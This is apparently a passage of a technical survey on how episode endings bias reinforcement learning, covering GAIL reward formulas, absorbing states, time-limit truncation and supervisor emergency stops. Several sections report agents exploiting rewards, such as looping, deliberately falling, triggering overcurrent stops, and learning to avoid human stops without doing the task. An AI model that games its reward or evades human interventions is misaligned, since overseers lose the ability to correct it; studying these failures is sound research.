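The best-known method of this kind is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. It trains the agent against a discriminator, a program that takes a state and an action and estimates the probability D that they came from the expert. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent runs some episodes under its current policy.
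2. The discriminator trains on a mixture of the agent's steps and the expert's steps, each labelled with its origin.
3. A formula converts D into a reward for each of the agent's steps.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy to increase the total reward.

If a step makes up a share e of the expert's data and a share a of the agent's, the best estimate is D = e/(e + a). A step that only the agent takes has D = 0, and a step that both take equally often has D = 0.5. Once the agent behaves exactly like the expert, D is 0.5 everywhere. (Some papers, including the original one, define D as the probability that a step did not come from the expert, as Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, point out.)

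Three formulas are common in the third step. The table gives their values with natural logarithms.

| D | Positive: −log(1 − D) | Negative: log D | Neutral: log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |
| After the end | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three formulas increase with D, so they give higher rewards to steps that resemble the expert's. If every episode has the same length, maximising any of them brings the agent's behaviour closer to the expert's, though each measures the distance differently. If the agent can influence the length, the last row of the table also matters. A designer who writes a reward by hand can account for the zero reward after the episode ends, but a learned reward can't do this if the discriminator gets no data from after the end.

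### Survival bias and termination bias

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) identified this problem and illustrated it with two states and a goal. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again and then to the goal.

Half of the expert's steps are from 1 to 2 and half are from 2 to the goal. For the agent, half are from 1 to 2, a quarter are from 2 back to 1, and a quarter are from 2 to the goal. A fully trained discriminator therefore gives D = 0.5 for moving from 1 to 2, D = 0 for going back and D = 2/3 for entering the goal. Under the positive formula, the rewards are 0.693, 0 and 1.099. With γ = 0.99, the returns are

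- expert's route: 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 = 1.78
- route with the loop: 0.693 + 0 + 0.980 × 0.693 + 0.970 × 1.099 = 2.44

The discriminator correctly gives the step back no reward, but the agent gains by taking it because it can then repeat a step that does have one. With these rewards, the expert's route has the higher return only if γ is below about 0.73. (Kostrikov and colleagues print rewards of 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms. The comparison comes out the same.)

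Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, derive a similar result for a perfect discriminator, which gives a reward of R for every expert action and 0 for any other. One step before the goal, the agent can finish and receive R. It can also step back and forth for ever, which is worth

γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR/(1 − γ²).

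Looping is worth at least as much as finishing whenever the discount factor γ is 0.618 or more, and almost 50 times as much when γ = 0.99.

The negative formula has the opposite effect. Suppose a robot has to keep hopping, and the expert never falls. If the robot imitates the expert perfectly, D is 0.5 and each step gives a reward of −0.69, so with a discount factor of 0.99, hopping forever has a return of −0.69/(1 − 0.99) = −69. If the robot throws itself to the ground instead, D might be 0.01 for that step, which gives a reward of −4.6. Falling has a much higher return than perfect imitation because it ends the episode and avoids all later negative rewards, as the stairwell did in the earlier example.

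The neutral formula gives a reward of zero at D = 0.5, so an agent that already matches the expert has no reason to prolong or shorten the episode. But early in training, the discriminator can easily tell the agent from the expert, and most rewards are negative. At D = 0.1, the reward is −2.2 per step. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents commonly learn to end the episode early at this stage instead of imitating the expert.

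### A learned reward for the absorbing state

Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), the algorithm of Kostrikov and colleagues, lets the discriminator see what follows the end. It adds one number to the description of every state, which is 1 in the absorbing state and 0 elsewhere. All other numbers are 0 in the absorbing state. When an episode reaches a terminal state, the program sends its last step to the absorbing state and adds one more step from there back to itself. It does this for the expert's recordings as well as for the agent's episodes. The discriminator then learns a reward r(s_a) for being in the absorbing state, and the return from the last ordinary step becomes

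R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + γ r(s_a) + γ² r(s_a) + … = r(s_T, a_T) + γ r(s_a)/(1 − γ).

In standard GAIL, the return at the final step T is only r(s_T, a_T). Computing the absorbing state's value in closed form would be the simplest to program, but Kostrikov and colleagues found it much less stable than estimating that value by bootstrapping.

Suppose again that D is 0.5 everywhere, now including the absorbing state. Under the positive formula, the agent receives 0.69 per step both before and after the end, so every episode is worth 69 however long it lasts. Under the negative formula, every episode is worth −69, so the formula alone no longer favours long or short episodes in either case. If the hopping expert never falls, the absorbing state is missing from its recordings, and D there is low. At D = 0.01, the negative formula gives −4.6 on every step after a fall, about −460 in total, so the robot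 does better to keep hopping. If the expert always finishes and the agent rarely does, D in the absorbing state is above 0.5 and the agent gains by finishing.

Kostrikov and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm and three blocks. In one task, the arm had to reach a given block in as few frames as possible. In the other, it had to push one block next to another. People demonstrated both tasks in virtual reality. With the positive formula and no reward for the absorbing state, the agent failed completely even with 600 demonstrations, while DAC quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

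Separately from its correction for bias, DAC reuses stored steps, which reduced the experience it needed by a factor of about ten on average. With four demonstrations per task, it outperformed GAIL within a million steps on all the standard simulated robots tested. GAIL can need up to 25 million steps to converge.

### Several exits and the neutral reward

DAC uses one absorbing state for all exits. Jena and colleagues object that an agent may then fail to distinguish success from other ways of ending the episode. If the expert always finishes, the absorbing state looks like expert behaviour, even when the agent reached it by walking into lava.

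This can happen in the long corridor, where the goal is 20 steps away and the pit is 2 steps away. Suppose DAC uses the neutral formula with γ = 0.99, and D is 0.9 in the absorbing state because the agent has rarely ended an episode so far. Each step there gives a reward of 2.2, for a discounted total of 220 from the moment of arrival. If the agent matches the expert on the way to the goal, those steps give 0, and the return is 0.99²⁰ × 220 ≈ 180. If it takes two steps to the pit with D = 0.01, those steps give about −9 in total, but the agent reaches the absorbing state sooner, and the return is about 206.

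This incentive should weaken with training. Once the agent often falls into the pit, the absorbing state becomes common in its own data and D drops there. The discriminator can also identify the steps that lead to the pit. The objection is therefore more about the course of training than about what a perfect imitator would do. A designer could also have the absorbing state record how the episode ended, instead of setting everything else to zero. The expert's recordings would then contain the state after the goal but never the state after the pit.

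Jena and colleagues propose using the neutral formula without an absorbing state. An earlier method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), and DAC's own pseudocode use the same formula. Jena and colleagues again assume a perfect discriminator, which now gives R for expert actions and −R for others. One step before the goal, finishing is worth R and leaving by a wrong exit is worth −R. Looping is worth −R + γR − γ²R + … = −R/(1 + γ), which is also negative, so finishing is best for every γ. The argument does not cover early training, when even sensible steps have negative rewards.

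The comparison used five small grid tasks. In Empty and DoorKey, only the goal ends the episode. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends it, but only the red one counts as a success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent has to open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue door always ends the episode. DistShift has lava as well as a goal. The table gives the share of successful episodes.

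| Method | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive formula | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Negative formula | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| DAC | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Neutral formula | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The positive formula clearly failed, since its agents kept going until time ran out. The other differences are less certain. Each figure comes from three training runs with 20 test episodes each, so the gap between 0.93 and 0.97 is about two episodes. The negative formula is described as a failure on tasks with several exits, but it did much better than that suggests. Jena and colleagues wrote their own version of DAC, which does not reuse old steps, so slower learning may explain part of its poor result.

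Another way to separate good exits from bad ones is to judge the whole episode. In *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020) use a discriminator with a memory, which takes in everything the agent did. They give the agent a single reward on the last step, partly to avoid survival bias, so extra steps do not add reward. The agent follows written instructions in a grid world and ends each episode itself with a "Done" action, which they also add to the end of every demonstration.

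The agent succeeded much more often when "Done" ended the episode. Its success rate was 99.7% for going to an object, 99.2% for picking one up and 99.6% for putting one next to another, compared with 63.8%, 47.3% and 15.9% when "Done" did not end the episode. Żołna and colleagues explain that shorter episodes let the agent see more episodes in the same number of frames.

### High scores from a matching bias

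A biased algorithm can score well if its bias happens to suit the task. Kostrikov and colleagues showed this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. They replaced the discriminator with a constant output of D = 0.5, so the agent received 0.69 for every step and no information about the expert. It scored around 1,000, which was about a third of the expert's score but higher than that of behavioural cloning, which learns directly from the expert's actions. Jena and colleagues instead gave their agent a constant penalty of log 0.5, or about −0.69, per step and no demonstrations. It solved Empty every time, because reaching the goal was the only way to stop the penalties.

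Many benchmarks for imitation learning require a robot to stay upright, which favours the positive formula. Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks, in five of which an episode ends early if the robot falls or drops a pen. The positive formula performed much better than the others on these five, but adding an absorbing state removed its advantage. They conclude that the bias had driven much of the learning, more than imitation of the expert had, and they call an explicit absorbing state crucial when episodes vary in length. With an absorbing state, the neutral formula did best on demonstrations by trained agents, and the positive one did best on demonstrations by people.

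*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two tests for the bias. Both have three states. The agent always moves from state 0 to state 1, where it can go back or enter a terminal state. Episodes last at most ten steps. In EarlyTerm+, every step gives a reward of +1, so the best policy is to go back and forth until time runs out. In EarlyTerm−, every step gives −1, so the best policy is to enter the terminal state as soon as possible. An algorithm that always prolongs episodes passes the first test and fails the second, even though both come with demonstrations by an optimal expert.

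They trained each algorithm 15 times. The GAIL implementations in two software libraries, *imitation* and Stable Baselines, matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. A third implementation, by Justin Fu, succeeded on EarlyTerm− and did worse than random on EarlyTerm+. A researcher who ran only one of the tests could therefore have reported a perfect score for any of the three.

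Freire and colleagues also tested a program that learns rewards from comparisons between short segments of behaviour. Its results ranged from expert level to random. All segments had the same length and therefore the same total reward, so the comparisons provided no information and the agent's reward never changed from the one the program started with.

*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) compared eight formulas on six simulated robots. The table shows four of the formulas, with scores scaled so that about 1 means successful imitation.

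| Task | Positive | Negative | Neutral | e^D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| BipedalWalker | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Hopper | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Reacher | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Walker2d | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |

These tasks hardly test for survival bias, so they give little support to Wang's suggestion that it may be less widespread than people think. HalfCheetah and Reacher have fixed-length episodes, and all four formulas work there. In the other four tasks, an episode usually ends early because the robot has fallen over, so a survival bonus encourages the behavior the task requires.

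This also helps to explain why the neutral formula did best on the grids of Jena and colleagues but failed on Hopper. Its negative rewards early in training push the agent to end the episode, which helps in a grid but hurts when a robot must not fall. The learning algorithm matters too, since the neutral formula worked very well on BipedalWalker when Wang used a different algorithm.

The last column shows that a large survival bonus is not enough. The formula e^D gives a reward between 1 and 2.7 on every step, even when the agent behaves nothing like the expert. Wang suspects that the guaranteed reward of 1 obscures the difference between good and bad behaviour early in training.

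### Methods and libraries in 2025 and 2026

GAIL is still a standard point of comparison. Researchers now often avoid the problem by fixing the length of episodes, so the agent cannot gain by making them longer or shorter. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), Chirra, Teoh and colleagues run every episode of their simulated robots for 1,000 steps, citing the paper on the *imitation* library. They let episode length vary in MinAtar, a set of small video games, because fixing it made performance much worse. There, the neutral and negative formulas performed poorly, probably because their mostly negative rewards encouraged the agents to end episodes early.

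Chirra and colleagues had a language model propose 200 new reward formulas and kept the one whose agents came closest to the expert. With x = log D − log(1 − D), it is

r = 0.5 × sigmoid(x) × (tanh(x) + 1).

This reward lies between 0 and 1. It is 0.25 at D = 0.5 and 0.002 at D = 0.12, which they regard as typical of random behaviour. The positive formula falls only from 0.69 to 0.13 over the same range, so it still rewards an agent for surviving while it acts randomly. The new formula outperformed the older ones on the MinAtar games, where losing ends the episode and survival is useful. On a task that the agent should finish quickly, however, it comes close to the case that Jena and colleagues analysed, where expert actions earn a positive reward and other actions earn almost nothing. Looping would then be worth more than finishing at any usual discount factor.

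The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes a method that caps the positive formula because the formula rises sharply as D approaches 1. The cap limits the survival bonus but doesn't remove it. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) points out that when the discriminator separates agent and expert perfectly, the agent's reward is nearly constant. If episodes vary in length, the agent can then increase its return only by making them longer when the reward is positive or shorter when it is negative.

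Some methods learn the value of each action directly from the demonstrations, without a separate discriminator. In *LS-IQ*, Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) show that these methods can have the same bias, because IQ-Learn, the leading one at the time, gives absorbing states a reward of zero. Their own method amounts to learning with fixed rewards, for example +1 for the expert's steps and −1 for the agent's, and it also counts rewards in the absorbing state. It improved most on earlier methods in tasks with absorbing states. *RAPID* (2025) uses LS-IQ to train a planner for fast drone flight and also handles absorbing states explicitly. *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, a theoretical paper by Zhou, Li and colleagues from September 2026, still names GAIL and LS-IQ as examples of methods that work well in practice.

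A related error occurs outside imitation learning. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) studies agents that learn to reach goals by comparing the future states that follow different actions. If failure ends the episode, the states that would have come later are missing from the data. Suppose two actions lead to the same states whenever the agent survives, but one kills it half the time. A method that uses only the relative frequencies of observed states will rate both actions equally and overestimate the dangerous one. The paper corrects for the missing states both when the agent estimates values and when it updates its policy, which improved both survival and success at reaching goals. The correction counts an episode as survived if it reaches its time limit without an observed failure.

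## Robots: goals, falls, time limits and human stops

A reward of −1 per step sends the corridor robot into the stairwell because that is the nearest place where the episode ends. The same reward can work well when the episode ends only at the goal. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) used it to train four real robots, without a learned reward or a bonus for progress. They call these minimum-time tasks because the return is minus the number of steps the robot takes to reach the goal.

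### Training with −1 per step

They first formulated the same simulated task in three ways. In this task, an arm with two joints has to move its fingertip to a target and keep it there.

- With the guiding reward, the agent loses the distance to the target at every step outside it and gains 1 at every step inside. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps.
- With the contact reward, the agent gains 1 at every step inside the target and nothing outside. Episodes again last 1,000 steps.
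- In the minimum-time version, the agent loses 1 at every step until the fingertip is in the target and almost at rest, which ends the episode.

Over 30 runs of each version, agents learned fastest with the guiding reward. The minimum-time agents learned more slowly and less evenly, but their final policies were the best. They reached the target about three times as fast when it was large and twice as fast when it was small, and they stayed on it longer. With the small target, they also collected more guiding reward than the agents trained on that reward. This may be partly because a minimum-time agent can end the episode only by braking at the target, while agents trained on the other two rewards often failed to slow down enough.

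*Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) turns the same arm task into a shortest-path problem in much the same way, with a small extra penalty for large actions. It also reports faster learning with update formulas that account for random episode lengths.

In the set-up of Vasan and colleagues, running out of time does not end the episode. The program moves the arm to a new starting position, subtracts a penalty for the steps the reset takes, and continues with the same target. With a time limit of 100 steps and a reset penalty of 20, a robot that times out three times and then reaches the target 25 steps after the last reset has a return of −3 × 120 − 25 = −385.

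Vasan and colleagues therefore tune the time limit as a setting of the training method. A long limit gives the robot more time to find the goal, but the robot may spend that time stuck somewhere useless. To compare limits, they let an untrained policy take random actions for 20,000 steps and count how often it reaches the goal. In simulation, agents learned better with the limits under which the untrained policy reached the goal more often.

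They consider ten hits in 20,000 steps enough. At that rate, one recorded step in 2,000 reaches the goal, so about one in eight training batches of 256 steps contains such a step. Without these hits, every step has the same reward and the agent cannot tell good actions from bad ones. Discounting makes distant goals even harder to learn. The minimum-time reward doesn't need a discount factor, but the training algorithm used γ = 0.99. The return is then −100 for never arriving and about −95 for arriving after 300 steps, so the two are hard to tell apart.

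The robots learned from camera images, starting from random behaviour, with five runs per task.

| Task | Time limit | Hits in 20,000 steps | Training steps | Robot time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm: move the camera to a bean bag | 3, 6 or 30 s | 12.6, 13.0 or 7.8 | 60,000 | 40 min |
| UR5 arm: reach a red blob on a screen | 6 s | 14.4 | 100,000 | 1.1 h |
| Create, a wheeled robot: reach a green sticky note | 15 s | 18.8 | 100,000 | 1.25 h |
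| Vector, a small wheeled robot: find its charger | 30 s | 11.0 | 160,000 | 4.4 h |

Vasan and colleagues report 1.11 hours for the Franka arm, but 60,000 steps at 25 per second take 40 minutes. Learning succeeded on all four tasks. The times exclude resets and battery charging, so the abstract's claim that robots learn within two to three hours is optimistic for Vector. On the two arms, minimum-time policies were slightly faster and stayed on the target longer than policies trained with a guiding reward.

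The robot experiments support the ten-hit rule only weakly, because they don't include a task that fell short of ten hits and then failed. The time limit may also matter less in other tasks. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) covers MountainCar, a standard task in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley. With a reward of −1 per step, agents learned about equally well at most reset rates and slightly worse at the highest ones. The paper's explanation is that the penalty provides a learning signal at every step, so finding the goal is no longer the main difficulty.

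### Why the other exits matter

In these robot tasks, an episode ends only when the robot succeeds. Suppose a designer adds a safety rule that also ends the episode when the arm hits the table. If the table is 5 steps away and the target is 25, the best policy is to hit the table.

The designer can avoid this by treating a collision like a time-out. An arm that hits the table after 5 steps then loses 20 for the reset and still has to reach the target, for a total of about −50. The penalty has to be large enough, because the agent would gain by colliding if a reset often put the arm next to the target and the penalty were close to zero. If the penalty matches the actual duration of the reset, the agent can't improve its return by colliding unless that really saves time.

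When a crash ends the episode, designers often change the step reward so that the robot doesn't benefit from crashing early. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) describes a mobile robot that receives 10 for reaching its goal, plus step rewards for speed, smoothness and staying near its path. Each step reward ranges from −1 to 1. A range from −1 to 0 would express the same preferences, but the paper uses the wider range "to discourage the policy from learning to crash immediately".

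### The termination flag

Many robot-learning algorithms learn values by bootstrapping. After a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, the algorithm moves its estimate for s towards the temporal-difference target

y = r + γ(1 − d)V(s′).

Here d is the termination flag, which is 1 if the step ended the episode and 0 otherwise. The target for the last step is therefore just r, which gives everything after the end a value of zero.

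Suppose a walking robot receives the same reward at every step, including the one on which it falls, and γ = 0.99.

| Reward per step | Value of ordinary states | Target for an ordinary step | Target for a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −50 | −0.5 + 0.99 × (−50) = −50 | −0.5 |
| +0.5 | +50 | 0.5 + 0.99 × 50 = 50 | 0.5 |

With negative rewards, a fall looks 49.5 points better than carrying on, and with positive rewards it looks 49.5 points worse.

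A value of zero after a fall is correct if the task really ends there. Falling is then the optimal policy under the negative reward, and a better algorithm would only learn to fall sooner, so the designer has to change the reward or the exit. If the task continues after the program stops the episode, zero is an error in the value estimate and the algorithm needs correcting. To tell the two cases apart, one can ask what an agent with exact values for the designer's stated task would do.

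### Undervaluing the end

Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, argues that the usual zero is neutral only if rewards average zero. He considers it more dangerous to overvalue an end than to undervalue it. An agent that overvalues a failure repeats it, while an agent that undervalues a success merely goes on exploring. He therefore proposes always valuing the end slightly too low, using the target

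y = r + γV(s′) − U,

where U is never negative.

To derive U, he models the end as an absorbing state with an unknown constant reward. He assumes that the last transition reaches this state only partly and that the rest follows one step later. The resulting correction could have either sign, so he replaces it with an upper bound that cannot be negative. If we write V_r = r/(1 − γ) for the value of receiving the last reward for ever, then for γ close to 1,

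U ≈ κ × ( |V(s′) − V(s)| + |V_r − V(s)| ).

With γ = 0.99 and his default setting, κ is about 0.12. Suppose V(s) = −50, the last reward is −0.5 and the network estimates the fallen state at −60. Then V_r is also −50, U is about 1.2, and the target is −0.5 − 59.4 − 1.2 = −61.1 instead of −0.5. If the estimated value doesn't change at the end, U is zero and the target is −50, the same as for an ordinary step. The method therefore has little effect when an episode stops in a steady state, as often happens at a time limit.

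Kobayashi compared this rule with the usual zero and with ordinary bootstrapping, which ignores the flag. He tested each with a PPO-based algorithm and a SAC-based one, in 12 runs per condition. In Pendulum, a cart balances a double pendulum, and the episode ends when the pendulum falls. Reacher is the standard version of the arm task. He added a constant to the rewards so that they were always positive or always negative. The table shows the mean scores under the original rewards, where higher is better.

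| Algorithm and rule | Pendulum, positive | Pendulum, negative | Reacher, positive | Reacher, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-based, zero | 5,501 | 36 | −12.0 | −8.6 |
| PPO-based, ordinary | 1,031 | 61 | −7.2 | −7.3 |
| PPO-based, undervalued | 8,003 | 6,020 | −10.3 | −11.4 |
| SAC-based, zero | 8,662 | 36 | −15.2 | −6.3 |
| SAC-based, ordinary | 9,357 | 6,443 | −6.1 | −7.3 |
| SAC-based, undervalued | 9,358 | 8,132 | −7.2 | −8.0 |

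The added constants change the optimal policy in Pendulum because the agent can influence the length of the episode, although Kobayashi says that they should not and cites the 1999 theorem on reward shaping. A good agent scores about 9,358 in 1,000 steps, or 9.36 per step. After Kobayashi subtracts 10 from each reward, balancing earns −0.64 per step, for a discounted total of −64 with γ = 0.99. An agent that scores 36 lets the pendulum fall after about four steps and loses only about 4 points under the new rewards. The agents that learned to fall had therefore found a better policy for the rewards they were given. Agents trained with the undervaluing rule scored well because the rule made them pursue something other than those rewards.

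In Reacher, all episodes have the same length, so adding a constant to every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The zero rule's poor results with positive rewards must therefore come from the learning process. Kobayashi treated time limits as true terminations in these simulations. In a good episode the arm is at the target when time runs out, so the zeros probably lowered the estimated value of the states where the arm should stay.

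His remedy is less convincing when failure doesn't end the episode. On each of four DeepMind Control Suite tasks that normally end only at a time limit, ordinary bootstrapping had the highest mean score with the SAC-based algorithm. We would expect this, because when a time limit cuts off an episode, the value of the last state is the right estimate of the reward that would have followed.

He also tested the rules on a real robot made of five joints in a chain, hanging from a bar. The robot had to swing as widely as possible with all its joints moving together. Its reward was always negative and did not include motor current, but the episode ended in failure if any motor drew more than 1 ampere.

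In all three trials with the zero rule, the agent learned to trigger the overcurrent stop as quickly as possible. With ordinary bootstrapping, it kept failing without learning to limit the current, because nothing in its data showed why the episodes ended. Only the undervaluing rule led to synchronised swinging. The zero-rule agent was again following the reward as written, and a positive reward or a penalty for overcurrent could have removed the incentive to trigger the stop. Kobayashi accepts that careful reward design avoids the problem, but he doesn't think every robot user should need to know this.

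### Survival bonuses for walking robots

Walking robots usually receive a reward for speed and penalties for effort, jerky movement and collisions. Early in training, the penalties can outweigh the reward, which gives the robot an incentive to fall. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows that falling early becomes a local optimum for an inverted pendulum when every step is penalised and a fall ends the episode. Adding a survival bonus or a termination penalty makes the problem much easier to optimise. According to the paper, earlier work had not emphasised this danger enough.

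The bonus can also be too large. Suppose a beginner loses 0.8 per step by stumbling along, while a skilled walker gains 1 per step. With γ = 0.99, stumbling on for ever is worth −80, so without a bonus the beginner does better to fall at once. A bonus above 0.8 removes this incentive. But suppose the skilled walker also has a 1% chance of falling at every step, while standing still is safe and earns only the bonus b. The two options are then worth

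- walking: (1 + b)/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99) = (1 + b)/0.0199
- standing still: b/(1 − 0.99) = b/0.01

Standing still is worth more than walking when the bonus b is above about 1.01. With a bonus of 5, standing still is worth 500 and walking about 302. The designer would have to choose a bonus between 0.8 and 1.01, or change it during training.

If all rewards are positive, giving zero reward after a fall is enough to deter falling. *DeepMimic* (2018), a method for simulated characters that copy recorded movements, ends the episode when the torso or head touches the ground and gives no reward for the remaining time. Ending the episode then also improves the early training data, which would otherwise consist mostly of characters struggling on the ground.

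*CaT* (2024), short for "Constraints as Terminations", extends the idea to rules that a legged robot should obey. When the robot breaks one, the algorithm multiplies its future rewards by 1 − δ, where δ grows with the violation, but the simulation continues. A violation with δ = 0.2 lowers the robot's return by 10 if its future rewards are worth 50, but raises it by 10 if they are worth −50. The method therefore needs high enough rewards, which the designer can arrange by adding a constant. Because the robot keeps collecting data after breaking a rule, it can also learn how to recover.

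*Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) uses random termination for a similar purpose. When the robot tilts more than 63 degrees from upright, the episode ends with a probability of 0.01 per step, which gives the robot about a hundred steps on average to regain its balance. During training, some robots are also temporarily immune from termination on impact. The critic, which estimates values, receives a flag for this immunity because it would otherwise have to give the same value to two situations with different chances of ending.

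### Time limits and truncation

The critic can predict a fall from the robot's posture and speed, but it usually cannot predict a time-out, because the robot's observations do not include the elapsed time. The program stops the episode at the time limit to give the robot a fresh start, although the walking task would otherwise continue.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) therefore distinguishes two cases. If the agent has to do its best within a fixed time, the end is part of the task. If the time limit only helps training, stopping there is called truncation, and the algorithm should bootstrap from the last state, using the target r + γV(s′) even though the episode stops. In a small grid with two goals, bootstrapping at the time limit let the agent learn to always go for the more rewarding goal, which is the best policy without a limit. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports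 significant improvements from the same change on simulated walking robots, especially those whose episodes often reach the time limit. According to *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), making this distinction is now standard practice for algorithms that reuse stored data.

A short calculation shows the size of the error. Suppose a robot walks steadily, earns 0.5 per step and has γ = 0.99, so that every state is worth 50. If the program stops each episode after 1,000 steps and treats the stop as terminal, one target in a thousand is 0.5 instead of 50. Since the critic can't tell when this will happen, it learns an average:

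V = 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.999 × V, which gives V ≈ 45.5.

With a limit of 100 steps, the estimate falls to about 25. Like the random ending that represents discounting, the time limit makes the agent more short-sighted. It also adds noise, because identical states have very different targets.

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues measured the effect on ANYmal, a four-legged robot. They trained a policy for rough ground in under 20 minutes by simulating thousands of copies of the robot at once. Each copy started again when it fell or after 20 seconds (1,000 steps). The policy was updated every 24 steps, so a full episode covered about 40 updates and time-outs could occur at any point in the data. They note that popular software did not distinguish time-outs from falls.

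They then trained the robots with and without bootstrapping at time-outs. Bootstrapping raised the total reward by about 10% to 20% on both flat and rough ground and greatly reduced the critic's error, but the robots could also learn without it. This is plausible because a robot that cannot predict or cause a time-out cannot learn to seek one. Wrongly treating the value after a time-out as zero makes the robot's value estimates less accurate, but it doesn't give the robot a way to end the episode on purpose, as falling does.

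If the agent knows when the episode will end, or the task gives its reward at a fixed time, a time limit can create a real incentive to exploit the ending. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) describes a legged robot that has to reach a target position by the end of the episode. If the reward depended only on the final moment, the robot would learn to jump or lean towards the target just before time ran out. In simulation, the reset comes before the robot hits the ground, but a real robot would crash. More accurate value estimates would not prevent the jump, because it is the best policy for an episode that stops in mid-air. The paper's reward instead covers a period at the end of the episode, so the robot has to reach the target and stay there.

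### Stops by a supervisor

A person watching a robot can also end its episode. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies emergency stops, in which the supervisor halts the robot without showing it what to do instead. The robot doesn't know the true reward for the task. It receives −1 for a stop and 0 otherwise, and it starts from a prior policy that can already do part of the task, for example from imitating demonstrations.

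An agent can learn to avoid human stops without learning to do the task. In one experiment, the supervisor stopped a simulated lunar lander when it descended too fast near the ground. Agents trained with RLIF, an earlier method that learns only from the stops, kept the lander away from the ground altogether. The new method, RIFT, adds a penalty for departing from the prior policy, and its agents learned to land. RLIF did well when the supervisor stopped almost every poor action, because then few policies other than the right one could avoid being stopped.

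The program also has to decide whether a stop counts as a termination or a truncation. Suppose the state after a stop is worth 50 and γ = 0.99. The targets for the last step are

- termination: −1
- truncation: −1 + 0.99 × 50 = 48.5
- no stop: 0.99 × 50 = 49.5

Under truncation, a stop costs the agent 1 point, as the designer intended. Under termination, it costs 50.5.

Pronovost and colleagues tested the terminal flag by itself by setting the reward for a stop to zero, so the agent should have kept to its prior policy. But when they marked stops as terminal, the agent still learned to avoid them, and its success rate at landing collapsed. They explain that a terminal stop cuts off all the agent's other rewards, including one for staying close to the prior policy. This explanation implies that the other rewards are positive on balance. If they were negative, the same flag should make the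 agent seek stops.

The trained policies were tested without a supervisor, so the intended task does not end where a supervisor would have stopped the robot. For that task, it is wrong to estimate the value after a stop as zero. A designer who marks stops as terminal without noticing this trains the agent on a different task from the intended one.

With truncation, RIFT landed successfully in about 99% of trials even when the stop was up to 64 steps late, while RLIF's success rate fell from 62% to 2%. The supervisor in these experiments was a program built from an optimal policy, and people may be less consistent about when they press the button.

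In other applications, the supervisor never leaves. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model a passenger who may end the ride in a self-driving car. The passenger's annoyance builds up, so the decision to stop depends on the whole ride and not only on the latest mistake. Each action has a hidden cost c, and the chance of a stop at each step is

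ρ(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_h − b), where ρ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The number b measures the passenger's patience. With b = 5, the chance of a stop is about 0.7% per step when no costs have built up, 12% after three mistakes that cost 1 each, and 73% after six. If the total stays the same from then on, the ride lasts another 149 steps on average with no mistakes and about 8 with three. The road ahead may look identical in both cases, so a critic whose only input is the road averages over rides of very different expected lengths. Tennenholtz and colleagues correct this by learning the costs from past stops and adding the running total to the state. They also use the estimated chance of continuing as a discount factor that changes during the ride.

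Here, zero is the right value after a stop, because the ride is over and the agent earns nothing more. All rewards in the model lie between 0 and 1, so a stop can never raise the return. Tennenholtz and colleagues conclude that avoiding stops and maximising reward are aligned, unlike in the lunar lander experiment, where the agent could avoid stops instead of doing the task.

The method was tested in a driving game that rewards the agent for overtaking. In one version, the simulated passenger disliked the car collecting coins. In the other, a model trained on 512 stops by five people determined when the ride ended. The table shows the mean rewards over five runs.

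| Method | Coins | Model of human stops |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Fixed penalty for a stop | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| Learned costs and changing discount | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| The same, with the learned cost also subtracted at every step | 6.0 | 11.8 |
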